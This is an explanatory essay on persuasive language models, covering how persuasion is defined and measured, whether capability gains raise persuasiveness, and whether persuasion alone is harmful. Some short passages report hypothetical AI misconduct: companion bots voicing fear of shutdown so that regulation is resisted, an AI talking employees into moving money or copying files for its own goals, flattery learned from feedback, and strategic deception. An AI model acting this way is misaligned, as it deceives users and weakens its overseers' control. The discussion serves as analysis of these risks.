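# Persuasive language models: why researchers expect them to grow more persuasive, and whether persuasion alone is harmful

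## What persuasion by a language model is and how it is measured

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in their daily lives, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. Some of them talk to it about politics, and those conversations can shift their views. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters.

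Many researchers expect language models to become more persuasive as they become more capable, and fear the effects on politics, commerce and human judgement. Others reply that teachers, doctors and campaigners persuade people honestly every day, so the ability cannot be harmful in itself. Both positions depend on what counts as persuasion and how it is measured.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

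Take a doctor who wants a reluctant patient to start a daily tablet for high blood pressure.

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, without force or threat. A doctor persuades a patient to take a tablet if she talks to him and he decides to take it. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, uses a common definition by the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, which also requires that the attempt succeed, that the speaker intend the effect, and that the listener keep some freedom. Under this definition, a doctor who talks to a patient without changing his mind has only tried to persuade him. If he changes his mind after overhearing her praise the tablet to a colleague, she has influenced him but not persuaded him, because she did not intend to change his mind.

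Rational persuasion uses relevant facts and sound reasons that the listener can inspect and reject. For example, a doctor tells a patient how much a tablet lowers the risk of a stroke, what side effects it has, and how sure she is of both. McKenna borrows a strict test from the philosophers Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas, which also requires the patient to change his view because of the doctor's reasons. If he agrees only because of something he read that evening, she has not rationally persuaded him.

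Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses a surgeon who can describe the same operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. Some evidence suggests that patients choose the operation more often when they hear the survival figure, and philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who exploits this is manipulating them. The entry also describes a case from the medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in which a doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the intimidated patient takes it without believing that it is the best course.

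Deception is manipulation that works by creating a false belief. The doctor deceives her patient if she tells him he will die within the year without the tablet, knowing this is false. In *It’s really about something!*, an interview study on the use of breathing masks, one physician described patients being told they would get pneumonia and die without the mask, "even if it's not true".

The philosopher Kiener, in *Coercion*, defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what a person does. It is not a form of persuasion. The doctor coerces the patient if she has nurses hold him down or says she will stop treating his diabetes unless he swallows the tablet. Kiener defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, so "Without this you may have a stroke" is a warning rather than a threat, because the doctor is not proposing to make the patient worse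 off. Offers are harder to classify. "Take the tablet and I will go on treating your diabetes" sounds like an offer, but it is a threat if the patient was already entitled to that treatment.

The line between rational persuasion and manipulation is harder to draw in practice. One influential account defines manipulation as hidden influence, but most people would call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though they are visible. People can also manipulate others with accurate statements. McKenna gives the example of a historian who claims to set out the plain facts but selects only those that flatter a favourite figure. A doctor who lists a tablet's benefits and omits its side effects does much the same. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, point out that real conversations mix rational persuasion with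 manipulation, as when a fitness coach cites sound evidence on exercise and shames the client about his body in the same session.

El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" in a broad sense that covers both rational persuasion and manipulation, whereas McKenna treats manipulation as separate because it circumvents the listener's freedom. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, also prefer the broad sense, on practical grounds. A person or model instructed to change someone's opinion is likely to mix honest and manipulative means, so the broad sense fits the experiments.

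Definitions of persuasion written for people assume a speaker who wants something, but philosophers dispute whether a language model has beliefs or intentions. Jones and Bergen avoid this dispute by asking what led the model to produce persuasive text. Its training data may have included persuasive writing, its developers may have rewarded persuasion, or someone may have instructed it to persuade. In an experiment, the researchers write that instruction, so the intent is theirs. Deception can be treated similarly. If a chatbot misstates a drug's side effects regardless of its instructions, it is unreliable. If it describes them correctly when asked to inform but incorrectly when asked to sell the drug, it shows what Jones and Bergen call strategic deception, which poses a different and possibly greater risk.

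### What "more capable" means

A language model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights or parameters. In the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each mistake to improve the prediction. The model learns grammar, facts and, because people often argue in writing, patterns of argument. Post-training then shapes how the model answers and what its answers are meant to achieve. Developers may train it further on examples of good answers, or score its answers and reinforce those that score well.

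People who call one model more capable than another may mean several things. The simplest is that it has more parameters. Another is that its developers spent more computation, or "compute", on training it. For a rough estimate, researchers multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, and multiply the result by six:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

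*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) lists the models tested, and most of its figures for openly available models fit this formula. A larger model can use less training compute than a smaller one. Llama3-8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Qwen1.5-14B is nearly twice as large, but it was trained on 4 trillion tokens and used less than half the compute.

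Post-training can also make a model more capable without changing its size. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which they took to have the same scale but different post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when the model is used, while earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more data.

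Finally, "more capable" may just mean newer. A new generation usually changes several of these things at once, and companies often do not publish the details. For example, the compute estimate for GPT-4.5, which was a frontier model (one of the most capable available at the time) in May 2025, rests partly on remarks by industry insiders. A finding that newer models persuade better would not show which change made them more persuasive. It might be post-training and not size.

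### The standard experiment

Most experiments on AI persuasion share a design. The three studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, with a total of 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, are a very large example. A participant first reads a statement, usually a political opinion, and rates their agreement with it from 0 to 100. Researchers prefer statements with moderate support, because a participant who starts at 95 has little room to move up.

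A computer then randomly assigns the participant to a treatment group or a control group. With enough participants, random assignment spreads stubborn and well-informed people about evenly across both groups, so any later difference beyond the margin of error is due to the treatment. In the treatment group, she reads a persuasive message or converses with a model instructed to argue for a fixed position. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, these conversations ran from two to ten turns and lasted nine minutes on average. The control group has no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again.

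The persuasive effect of a message or conversation is the treatment group's average shift minus the control group's, in points on the 0 to 100 scale. For example, if the treatment group's average rises from 40 to 50 and the control group's rises from 40 to 41, the effect is nine points. The treatment group would have moved one point anyway, perhaps because people answer a little differently the second time.

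(50 − 40) − (41 − 40) = 9 points

Hackenburg and colleagues compare only the final ratings (50 − 41 in this example). They get the same answer because random assignment makes the groups start out alike on average.

An average effect of nine points could mean that every participant moved nine points further than they otherwise would have, or that 15% moved from 40 to 100 and the treatment did nothing to the rest. It does not mean that 9% of people changed sides. On average, the treated participants went from mild disagreement to the midpoint of the scale, which is still short of agreement. The size of the effect also depends on which participants are counted. Across the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, the average effect was 9.4 points for all participants and 15.2 for those who had disagreed at the outset.

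Percentages also need careful reading, because they compare one effect with another and can make a small difference in opinion sound large. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points more than a 200-word message written by the same model, which made the conversation 41% more persuasive.

Some experiments contact participants again weeks later, because opinions can return to where they were after the conversation ends. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up after a month, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. At that rate, between three and four of the invented nine points would remain.

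Two precautions make such results more trustworthy. The first is to preregister the study, which means filing the research plan in a public registry before collecting data. This makes it harder to search the results afterwards for a striking comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered all their studies and marked which analyses they had added later. The second precaution is to check whether dropouts skew the results. If the model annoys some participants so much that they leave, those who stay will look more persuadable than the public is. In these studies, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment. The researchers repeated their analysis assuming that none of the dropouts had changed their views, and the main results held.

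One variant of this design, used in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compares the model with human persuaders, including four world debating champions.

### What the number leaves out

Participants in these experiments have agreed to take part and receive money for it. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited theirs through Prolific, a website that pays people to complete studies, and required at least two turns of conversation. Participants could stop after that for the same fee, but went on for seven turns on average. Still, they had chosen to do a study, while a voter at home can leave the conversation after the first sentence. Other kinds of evidence are needed to tell how much of a laboratory effect remains outside the laboratory.

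The scale also measures stated opinion, which may not match what people do. A patient may rate a blood-pressure tablet at 80 and not take it. People may also agree to something without changing their opinion of it. *Paternalistic persuasion* (Fleisje, 2023) describes a recorded consultation at a Norwegian hospital in which a man awaiting a kidney stone operation dreaded the needle of a spinal block and wanted a general anaesthetic. The doctor argued at length for the spinal block, and the man finally but hesitantly consented, though his preference apparently had not changed. A rating scale might have shown almost no effect, even though the conversation determined which anaesthetic he received.

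In the standard design, the participant also hears only one persuader, arguing one side, before she gives her rating. The nine points in the example therefore measure the effect of a message that nobody opposes. In an election campaign, both sides have language models, and Jones and Bergen raise the possibility that the effects of the content produced for each side cancel out.

Lastly, the number does not separate rational persuasion from manipulation. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on persuasion and computing, gives three examples of appeals against smoking. One cites the risk of lung cancer and heart disease, another dwells on the fear and pain of the smoker's family, and the third falsely claims that a single puff can cause instant and irreversible brain damage. Each could move a smoker by nine points, so researchers have to read the conversations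 and check the claims to find out which kind of appeal a model has used.

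## The argument that better models will be more persuasive

The argument that language models will grow more persuasive starts with what it takes to persuade someone. In *The Persuasion Machine* (2026), an interview by Alan Rozenshtein and Renée DiResta, the psychologist David Rand describes a chatbot's conversation with a participant who believed that the 11 September 2001 attacks were an inside job. One of the participant's reasons was that jet fuel does not burn hot enough to melt steel. The chatbot agreed, then pointed out that steel loses half its strength at 650°C, enough to bring a building down. It answered the participant's other points in the same friendly way, and the participant's belief in the theory fell from 100 to 40 on a 0 to 100 scale.

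The chatbot needed to know something about steel. It also had to put the point clearly, see why it answered the objection, and deal with the doubts of this participant and not those of some average believer. The argument generalises from cases like this one:

1. Persuasion draws on knowledge, fluency, reasoning and a grasp of the listener.
2. Language models improve in all four as they become more capable.
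3. Improvements in these abilities continue to make a persuader more persuasive.
4. More capable language models will therefore be more persuasive.

The argument needs premise 3, though this is easy to overlook. A canvasser whose grammar is already perfect gains nothing from more grammar lessons, and a model could reach a similar limit. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the fear that no such limit exists and that models might become ever more persuasive as computing resources grow, in line with the "scaling laws" researchers have observed for other abilities.

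### Testing the premises

Knowledge has the best support of the four ingredients. Rand and his collaborators had a chatbot argue for a leading candidate shortly before national elections in Canada and Poland. When they forbade it to use facts and evidence, it lost more than half of its effect in Canada and more than three quarters in Poland. But in the same research, the accuracy of the chatbot's claims did not predict how well they persuaded, so a model that invents plausible facts might persuade as well as one that knows more.

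Speed matters too. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that coached human experts could tie with an AI when the researchers limited it to human speeds and message lengths. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from how many claims a model can deliver in a few minutes, which differs from being knowledgeable in the usual sense.

Fluency made early models more persuasive, but further improvements in it may add little. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) compared messages by models of different sizes and found that larger models were more persuasive partly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic. The best models in the sample already did both perfectly, and some far smaller models were about as persuasive. The paper took this as a sign that the gains from size, at least, might be close to their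 limit.

A better reasoner can build a better argument, but listeners may not need one, so the case that better reasoning will make models more persuasive is weaker than it looks. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), an essay that draws heavily on the ideas of the researcher Carl Shulman, Beth Barnes guesses that persuading most people is largely a matter of standard tactics, rhetorical flourish, and faked empathy and group loyalty. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) treats comprehension and persuasion as separate abilities. Its experimenters collected debates between models and people, then compared the models' analysis of the transcripts with that of human annotators. Participants found the models' debating coherent and logical, and the models often swayed them, which is evidence of persuasive skill but not of understanding. If Barnes is right, models'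 persuasive ability could far exceed their reasoning ability, which makes the worry about persuasion more pressing and the argument from better reasoning less necessary.

Understanding a listener could mean sounding as if one understands, or choosing arguments that suit a particular person. Models do well at the first. Researchers at the University of Sydney (2025) and the University of Washington concluded from a wide range of studies that language models now outdo most people at writing empathetically and persuasively. As for the second, Felix Simon notes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, fitting answers to people's attitudes and demographics did not make them much more persuasive. But a profile of age, party and opinions is a crude substitute for what a person says in conversation. The chatbot in Rand's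 example could address the participant's doubts because the participant had just typed them.

Premise 3 is the most doubtful. Rand describes the gains from size as logarithmic, which means that the effect follows a curve of this form:

persuasive effect = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Here a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Ten times as much compute adds b points, and adding another b points takes a hundred times the original amount. The curve keeps rising, but each further point takes far more compute than the last. It describes only the effect of size, though, and developers can also improve a model through post-training.

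The listener also limits how persuasive a model can be. In Rand's election studies, the chatbot moved opposing voters by about ten points in Canada and Poland but only three or four in the United States. He guesses that Americans had already heard so much about Donald Trump that the model had little new to tell them. If he is right, a better model would not have closed the gap. Jones and Bergen, drawing on research up to 2024, are similarly cautious. They expect more computing power and better algorithms, but think the effects measured so far are unlikely to produce the gravest harms that theorists describe. They leave open how much larger those effects might become.

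Better models will probably be somewhat more persuasive, mainly because they can supply more relevant claims in less time. But this argument gives no reason to expect persuasion to improve as fast as other abilities.

### Training a model to persuade

Nobody has to wait for persuasion to emerge from general progress. A developer, or a user with access to a model's weights, can train for it directly. Reinforcement learning, the form of post-training that rewards high-scoring answers, works best where scores are cheap and arrive quickly, and Barnes thought persuasion fitted the description. An advertiser can show two versions of a message to different people and see which sells more. A developer can pay people to chat with a model and then ask what they believe. She worked out what $100 million would buy at $20 an hour, with six ten-minute chats to the hour:

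($100,000,000 ÷ $20) × 6 = 30,000,000 conversations

Researchers have since tried the approach on a smaller scale. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) describes 1.57 million pairs of social media texts for training a model to rewrite unpersuasive text as persuasive text with the same meaning. Larger models were generally more persuasive, but this training significantly improved small ones. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise found that post-training and prompting could increase persuasiveness more than model size could. Models could therefore become more persuasive even if the gains from scale are limited, and a group that cannot afford a frontier model might still build a persuasive one.

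*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* applies reinforcement learning to Bayesian persuasion, a theory in which a persuader decides what information the listener will receive and the listener then updates her beliefs correctly. Suppose a buyer knows that 30 of every 100 used cars are sound, and will buy a car only if it has at least an even chance of being sound. With a perfect inspection, the seller sells 30 cars. If he instead chooses a laxer inspection that passes all 30 sound cars and 30 of the 70 unsound ones, half of the 60 cars that pass are sound, so the buyer takes them all. The seller doubles his sales even though the buyer knows how lax the inspection is and reasons correctly. A model that learned to choose information in this way could persuade even careful listeners without saying anything false.

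Companies may also produce persuasive systems by accident. Many want users to like a chatbot and return to it, and Barnes warned that training on simple customer feedback would reward a model for telling people what they want to hear. This leaves people's opinions unchanged, so it is not strictly persuasion, but it builds trust, and a person who trusts a chatbot on small matters may follow it on larger ones.

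The feedback is plentiful but less useful than it seems, because the answers people give straight after a conversation may not reflect lasting beliefs, and follow-up surveys take longer and cost more. Barnes also suggested that evolution may have left few easy tricks for a machine to find, since our ancestors presumably gained from both manipulating others and resisting manipulation. Direct training is therefore likely to produce models that are good at shifting survey answers, but it is much less clear whether it can produce lasting changes in belief.

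### Students who become professors

Today's language models can be compared to students who will become professors. A first-year student may argue well, but few people would change their minds about monetary policy because of what she says. Thirty years later, she knows the literature and the usual objections, and she has the authority of a professor. If language models improve in the same way while their users do not, users will find it increasingly hard to argue against them.

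Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* reports that experts already worry that models will come to know more than most of their users. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, expect human checks on AI to become "non-experts overseeing experts". A non-expert can still reject an expert's conclusion, but is less likely to find the flaw in the reasons for it.

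The comparison with a professor is misleading in other respects. Expertise is not the same as skill at persuading. A great scholar can be a dull lecturer, and a salesman who knows far less may persuade more people. Professors also have colleagues who read what they publish, and they risk their reputations if they mislead students. A chatbot speaks to each user in private and has no career to lose. The company behind it does have a reputation, but outsiders can protect the public from a misleading answer only if someone notices it.

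The comparison also supports the other side of the debate. A professor who convinces a student that the earth is four and a half billion years old has a large advantage in knowledge and authority, yet does her no harm, so that advantage cannot be what makes persuasion dangerous. The student is protected because she can read other books and ask other professors, and because this one has little to gain from deceiving her. Khan and colleagues offer some support for the value of a second expert. They had strong models with access to the relevant information debate each other before weaker judges who lacked it. More persuasive debaters helped the judges reach the truth, but a person alone with one chatbot has no opposing debater to listen to.

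### Two early forecasts

In 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Barnes used three cases to define what she was forecasting. In the most demanding, a person talks to an AI after being warned that it may lie or show fake evidence. The AI counts as highly competent if there is about an even chance that the person will trust it above other sources of information for the next few days. In one of the two milder cases, an AI companion influences its user, after some months, as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would. In the other, an assistant is so reliable on everyday questions that its user lets it filter the news.

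She estimated the chance that the system in each case would be technically possible, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She gave the demanding case 15% and each of the milder ones 30%, but called the numbers "very made-up".

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares this prediction with the record three years later. The prediction looks right for text conversations in experiments, where models have beaten champion debaters and professional canvassers. But Tadepalli finds hardly any sign of such persuasive power in the 2026 American midterm elections or in the covert influence operations that OpenAI has exposed.

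In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) defines persuasion broadly, to include relationship-building, mass persuasion and the other ways people influence each other. By that definition, he places current systems somewhere between the median person and the median professional, well short of the best human persuaders. He acknowledges that this is a rough judgement, and that researchers understand persuasive ability much less well than mathematical or cybersecurity ability. The order of events Altman predicted is therefore hard to check. On the evidence so far, his forecast has come true only for a narrow kind of persuasion.

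Barnes expected convincing conversational AI within about five years, which proved right. She also expected short contacts with an untrusted stranger to have little effect on anything important, which fits what Tadepalli found in the midterms. She was more concerned about prolonged contact, arguing that friends and partners shape our views far more than leaflets do because we spend years with them, and that political campaigns have never been able to give people that much attention. We can infer little from an ineffective campaign text about how persuasive a companion would be to someone who has talked to it every evening for a year. AI's failure to swing an election is good evidence against Altman's stronger claim but weak evidence against Barnes's milder cases.

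### Why a small advantage might be enough

Some people who worry about persuasive models think a small advantage might be enough to matter if it applied to enough people, and do not expect superhuman persuasion. In 2023, Stanford HAI's *AI's Powers of Political Persuasion* reported that messages by GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, moved readers by only a few points out of 100, but that such shifts could be significant across an electorate. An article from Bocconi University notes that a five-point swing across millions of voters can decide an election.

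The arithmetic is sound if the points are votes, not points on an opinion scale. If one side is set to win an election by 505,000 votes to 495,000, the losing side needs to convert 5,001 people. It must win over about one in ten if its chatbot talks to 50,000 of its opponent's supporters, but only about one in fifty if it talks to 250,000. A wider reach can make up for a weaker effect, but Simon argues that persuaders lack reach because people's attention is hard to get.

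A small advantage in cost could also matter. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that a chatbot persuades a voter for between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. At those rates, a campaign with $1 million would persuade 10,000 voters by traditional methods and roughly 13,000 to 21,000 with a chatbot. That is a useful saving, but it would not transform politics. A small advantage matters most when only one party has it, and this one would last only until the other side bought the same tool.

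### Three routes to harm

Persuasive ability does damage only in the service of some aim, and the fears differ over whose aim it would be.

The most familiar fear is that users will misuse persuasive models. Simon lists politicians who steer votes, swindlers, cult recruiters, and people who talk others into risking their health. All of this already happens, but it has so far needed human labour. Barnes mentions an estimate that Chinese party workers write about 500 million social media posts to improve the government's image, a job she thought could easily be automated. Safeguards do not reliably stop such uses. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) cites earlier research in which models, when prompted, frequently tried to persuade people on harmful topics. But a swindler with a chatbot still has to find an audience, which the covert operations have mostly failed to do.

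A company that runs a popular chatbot does not have that problem, because its users come to it. Suppliers' power should therefore be taken more seriously than the poor results of campaign bots would suggest. Rand thinks that, because millions of people ask ChatGPT for advice, it would be trivial for Altman to "put the finger on the scale" if he wanted people to think differently about some issue. A supplier could do so without any user having bad intentions or knowing about it, through post-training, the choice of training data, or the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation.

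In one conspicuous case, Elon Musk's company xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, and Grok's answers shifted dramatically, including its answers about what was true. DiResta observes that people have continued to use Grok to check facts since then. But the case also suggests that a company's control over its model has limits. The crude intervention soon became public, and if Musk wanted a general change in Grok's outlook, it did not show up in a small test by Rand's team, which compared the models with three professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok 4 came after Musk's complaints about its predecessor, but both it and Grok 3 agreed with the fact-checkers as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

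A more careful supplier would leave less evidence. The newsletter essay *Believe Me* points out that nobody can fact-check an article that contains no false facts but leaves out what matters. A newspaper's readers all see the same slant and can complain about it, but a chatbot can give each reader a different version, and it is unclear who could audit them all. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford describes a pessimistic view in which political camps try to take control of the sources models get their facts from, though he doubts that facts would lose all their value.

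Governments might also pressure suppliers, and suppliers might use the power to protect themselves. In one of Barnes's scenarios, companies resist regulation by having companion bots tell users that the bots are afraid of being modified or shut down. Much of this power depends on users not suspecting it. Rand says that reminding people that a model can make mistakes and may have instructions to take one side cut its persuasive effect in half, in experiments he had not yet written up.

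The remaining fear is that a system will persuade people in pursuit of its own aims. As Tadepalli describes it, an AI could convince people to act for it before it can act in the world by itself. It would not need a robot to move money or copy files if it could talk an employee into doing so. The growth argument alone does not show that this will happen, because experiments on persuasion mostly measure how well a model persuades when told to, and a model could be very good at that and never try it unasked.

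*Emergent Persuasion* examines this difference between ability and inclination. A developer might train a model to persuade people on harmless subjects for commercial purposes, and the habit might spread to harmful subjects the developer never considered. To use persuasion strategically, a system would also need goals that differ from its developers' and the foresight to pursue them. Barnes thought that persuasion would then be only one of the system's tools, and that attention should go to its goals. She judged the dangers of persuasion as a separate problem to be perhaps ten times smaller than those of AI systems with the wrong goals, but guessed that about a quarter of the disasters caused by such systems would involve persuasion on the scale of a whole society.

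## The objection that persuasion alone is not harmful

People who are unworried by persuasive models argue that the harm comes from the persuader's aims, whether the persuader is a swindler, a self-interested supplier or a machine with goals of its own. In their view, persuasive ability is no more harmful in itself than literacy, and keeping models unpersuasive would suppress a great deal of honest work along with the dishonest.

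If a teacher cannot persuade a class that heavy and light stones fall at the same speed, the students can only memorise the claim. If a doctor cannot persuade patients to take their tablets, more of them will have strokes. In court, lawyers for both sides try to persuade the same jury. Democratic politics also relies on persuasion, since parties have to give reasons for what they propose or oppose. El-Sayed and colleagues, whose main concern is harm, cite the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's ideal of a debate in which only the better argument has any force. They also report the standard view in medical ethics, which holds that rational persuasion is always permissible because it respects a person's capacity to reason. Many people pay to be persuaded, for example by study coaches and weight-loss programmes.

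The objection also holds that persuasion can do good. Someone who changes her mind for good reasons gains a truer belief and some understanding of why it is true, so a better persuader should do more good. Simon mentions that governments or platforms might use a persuasive model to help people stop smoking or to draw them away from harmful conspiracy theories.

McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, finds little that is irrational in being persuaded by a machine. Suppose a chatbot gives a user good arguments for lower taxes on the rich, and she thinks them over and becomes less sure that those taxes should rise. She has responded to new evidence, as people should, whatever the right tax rate is. A very well-informed and honest friend might have served her better, but few people have friends who are well informed about everything, and an ignorant friend would have served her worse. The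 argument depends on chatbots not being much less reliable than people, and McKenna deliberately sets aside operators who mean harm.

### Persuasion by evidence

Stafford calls the persuasiveness of language models good news about human reason, because they persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments. In the American part of the election research by Rand and his collaborators, the chatbot's most common strategies were politeness and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed models to try different strategies, including appeals to what other people think, the style of a parliamentary debate, and moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values. The instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best. Stafford concludes that models have found no secret words that change people's minds, and that the tricks psychologists have collected over recent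 decades matter less than evidence and argument.

The election result is weak support for this, as Stafford partly concedes, because the researchers had told the chatbot to make a respectful case based on argument. The other experiment is better evidence because it compared instructions, but it shows only that people change their minds when a model gives them many factual claims. That is encouraging about listeners, but it is little evidence about whoever is persuading them. A false statistic can work in the same way as a true one, and a listener who accepts it may be reasoning well from a bad premise.

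Stafford responds by imagining the same alarm about books. Books persuade because they contain facts and arguments, and people have been able to fill them with lies for thousands of years. The results were sometimes terrible, and Stafford gives the religious wars of the seventeenth century as an example. But societies developed ways to correct false books, including conversation, the press, fact-checkers and the evidence of events. Trust in language models can also change. Participants in the experiments gave the chatbot the benefit of the doubt, but Stafford expects people to stop doing so with models that prove unreliable, which would make those models less persuasive.

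This correction works only if somebody notices the lie. Users will soon stop trusting a chatbot that gives the wrong date for an election, but they may keep trusting one that describes its owner's safety record too favorably, because few will check. Stafford is probably right that trust would fall eventually, but many people could be misled in the meantime.

### What the definition leaves out

Simon uses "persuasion" to mean giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and "manipulation" to mean deceiving them. With these meanings, the objection is almost true by definition, because we would call any persuasion that deceived people manipulation. That makes the objection hard to refute but less useful, since we can't use it to determine whether a particular chatbot is persuading people or manipulating them.

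Experiments do not settle whether persuasion alone is harmful, because the average shift in opinion they measure combines the effects of sound argument and manipulation. Deception is also not the only concern, since a chatbot can wear a user down with reproaches without saying anything false.

### Harm of outcome and harm of process

El-Sayed and colleagues divide the harms of persuasion into two kinds. A harm of outcome comes from what a person believes or does after being persuaded. A harm of process comes from the way someone influenced the person, whatever the result. Their scheme combines these with the two forms of persuasion:

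| | Harm of process | Harm of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | No | Possible |
| Manipulation | Yes: it damages the person's autonomy or thinking | Possible |

Honest persuasion can lead to harm. For example, a carer might follow good advice to give a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Or a chatbot might give someone sound reasons to eat more healthily, and the person might become so strict about food that they develop an eating disorder. In both cases, the persuader did nothing wrong given the information available, and someone who raises the objection can accept these harms without giving it up. All advice carries this risk, and the remedy is usually more information.

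Many philosophers think manipulation differs from persuasion alone because it wrongs the person even when it turns out well. A doctor who frightens a patient into taking a useful tablet, for example, still treats him as an object to control. Other considerations can outweigh this wrong, such as an emergency with no time to explain, but they do not remove it.

El-Sayed and colleagues recommend that developers focus more on how a model persuades. AI companies now mostly try to prevent harmful outcomes, for example by forbidding content that encourages self-harm. This works in clear cases, but often the same advice helps one person and hurts another. Counting calories may bring one user to a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight. People agree more readily that a chatbot should not lie or bully than they do about which outcomes are bad. Manipulated people are also more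 likely to choose badly, so reducing manipulation should prevent some bad outcomes.

The scheme supports the objection in one respect, since under it rational persuasion involves no harm of process. But the same paper also gives a reason for caution, because the abilities that make a model good at honest persuasion can also make it good at manipulation. A chatbot that knows a user has suffered from burnout can give her better reasons to take a holiday, and one that knows she is prone to anxiety can frighten her more effectively. Personalisation does little harm in itself, but it makes both possible. Trust has a similar effect, since people are more open to good arguments from someone they like and also easier to deceive. A developer who improves these abilities for health coaching has therefore probably improved them for fraud as well.

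### When a change of mind is rational

Researchers cannot tell rational persuasion from manipulation just by checking whether a conversation contained facts and arguments, as McKenna explains in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*. A voter may read a careful argument about immigration and accept it only because it suits the party she already supports.

Persuasion can also be rational when it doesn't look like argument. A film of a factory farm may contain hardly any spoken argument, yet a viewer who turns against factory farming after seeing how the animals live is responding to relevant reasons. McKenna also discusses the legal scholar Dan Kahan's proposal for talking to conservatives about climate change, which is to appeal to their politics by presenting it as an opportunity for business and new technology. This may remove an obstacle that kept the audience from considering the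 evidence at all, even though it looks like a trick. If they then accept the evidence because it is good, they have changed their minds rationally.

Even a nudge, which is a change in how someone presents a choice, can give people a reason. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that an employer who enrols new staff in a pension automatically is in effect recommending the pension. Employees who have grounds to trust the employer are reasonable to stay in. By contrast, a picture of a fly in a urinal, which designers use to improve men's aim, changes behaviour without recommending anything.

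These examples broaden the objection, because they show that stories, pictures and appeals to values can change minds rationally too. They also make the objection harder to apply, because we cannot tell whether a chatbot persuades rationally by reading only its half of the conversation. We would need to know why its listeners changed their minds.

McKenna then raises a more serious difficulty, which is that a persuader can do something wrong even when the other person's change of mind is perfectly rational. The philosopher George Tsai describes Peter, who wants his daughter Claire to go to law school instead of studying philosophy. He bombards her with good arguments for law before she has had a chance to think it through. Claire may be right to accept them, but by pressing them on her at that moment, Peter makes it harder for her to reach her own decision.

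McKenna adds the case of Craig, who has a chronic illness and whose doctor is enthusiastic about a particular device. The doctor argues for it well and at length, but he has never lived with the illness and can say little about the cost and inconvenience of using the device. He also controls which treatments Craig can get, so Craig is under pressure to agree with him regardless of how good his arguments are.

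If Tsai and McKenna are right, El-Sayed and colleagues are too quick to say that rational persuasion involves no harm of process. The harm is probably smaller when the persuader is a chatbot, because it isn't the user's parent, it usually doesn't decide her treatment, and she can close the window. But Tsai's point about timing still applies. A student who asks a chatbot about law school before she has thought about it herself may get a polished case within seconds, and she may never work out what she would have said on her own.

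### An illustration: ability as an amplifier

A little arithmetic shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that a share q of all the persuasion in a society favours true claims, and the rest, 1 − q, favours false ones. Each attempt moves the listener's belief by e points on a 0 to 100 scale. The average attempt then moves belief towards the truth by:

q × e − (1 − q) × e = (2q − 1)e

The table gives the result for a few invented values.

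| Share that favours true claims (q) | Net move when e = 10 | Net move when e = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +6 | +12 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −2 | −4 |

An average attempt at persuasion brings people six points closer to the truth when four fifths of persuasion favours it, but takes them two points further away when only two fifths does. Doubling the persuasive effect doubles both figures, so more persuasive models help a society where most persuasion favours the truth and harm one where most of it does not. The objection is right that greater persuasiveness cannot make the result negative by itself. Worrying about more persuasive models is still reasonable, because nobody knows what share of persuasion will favour the truth.

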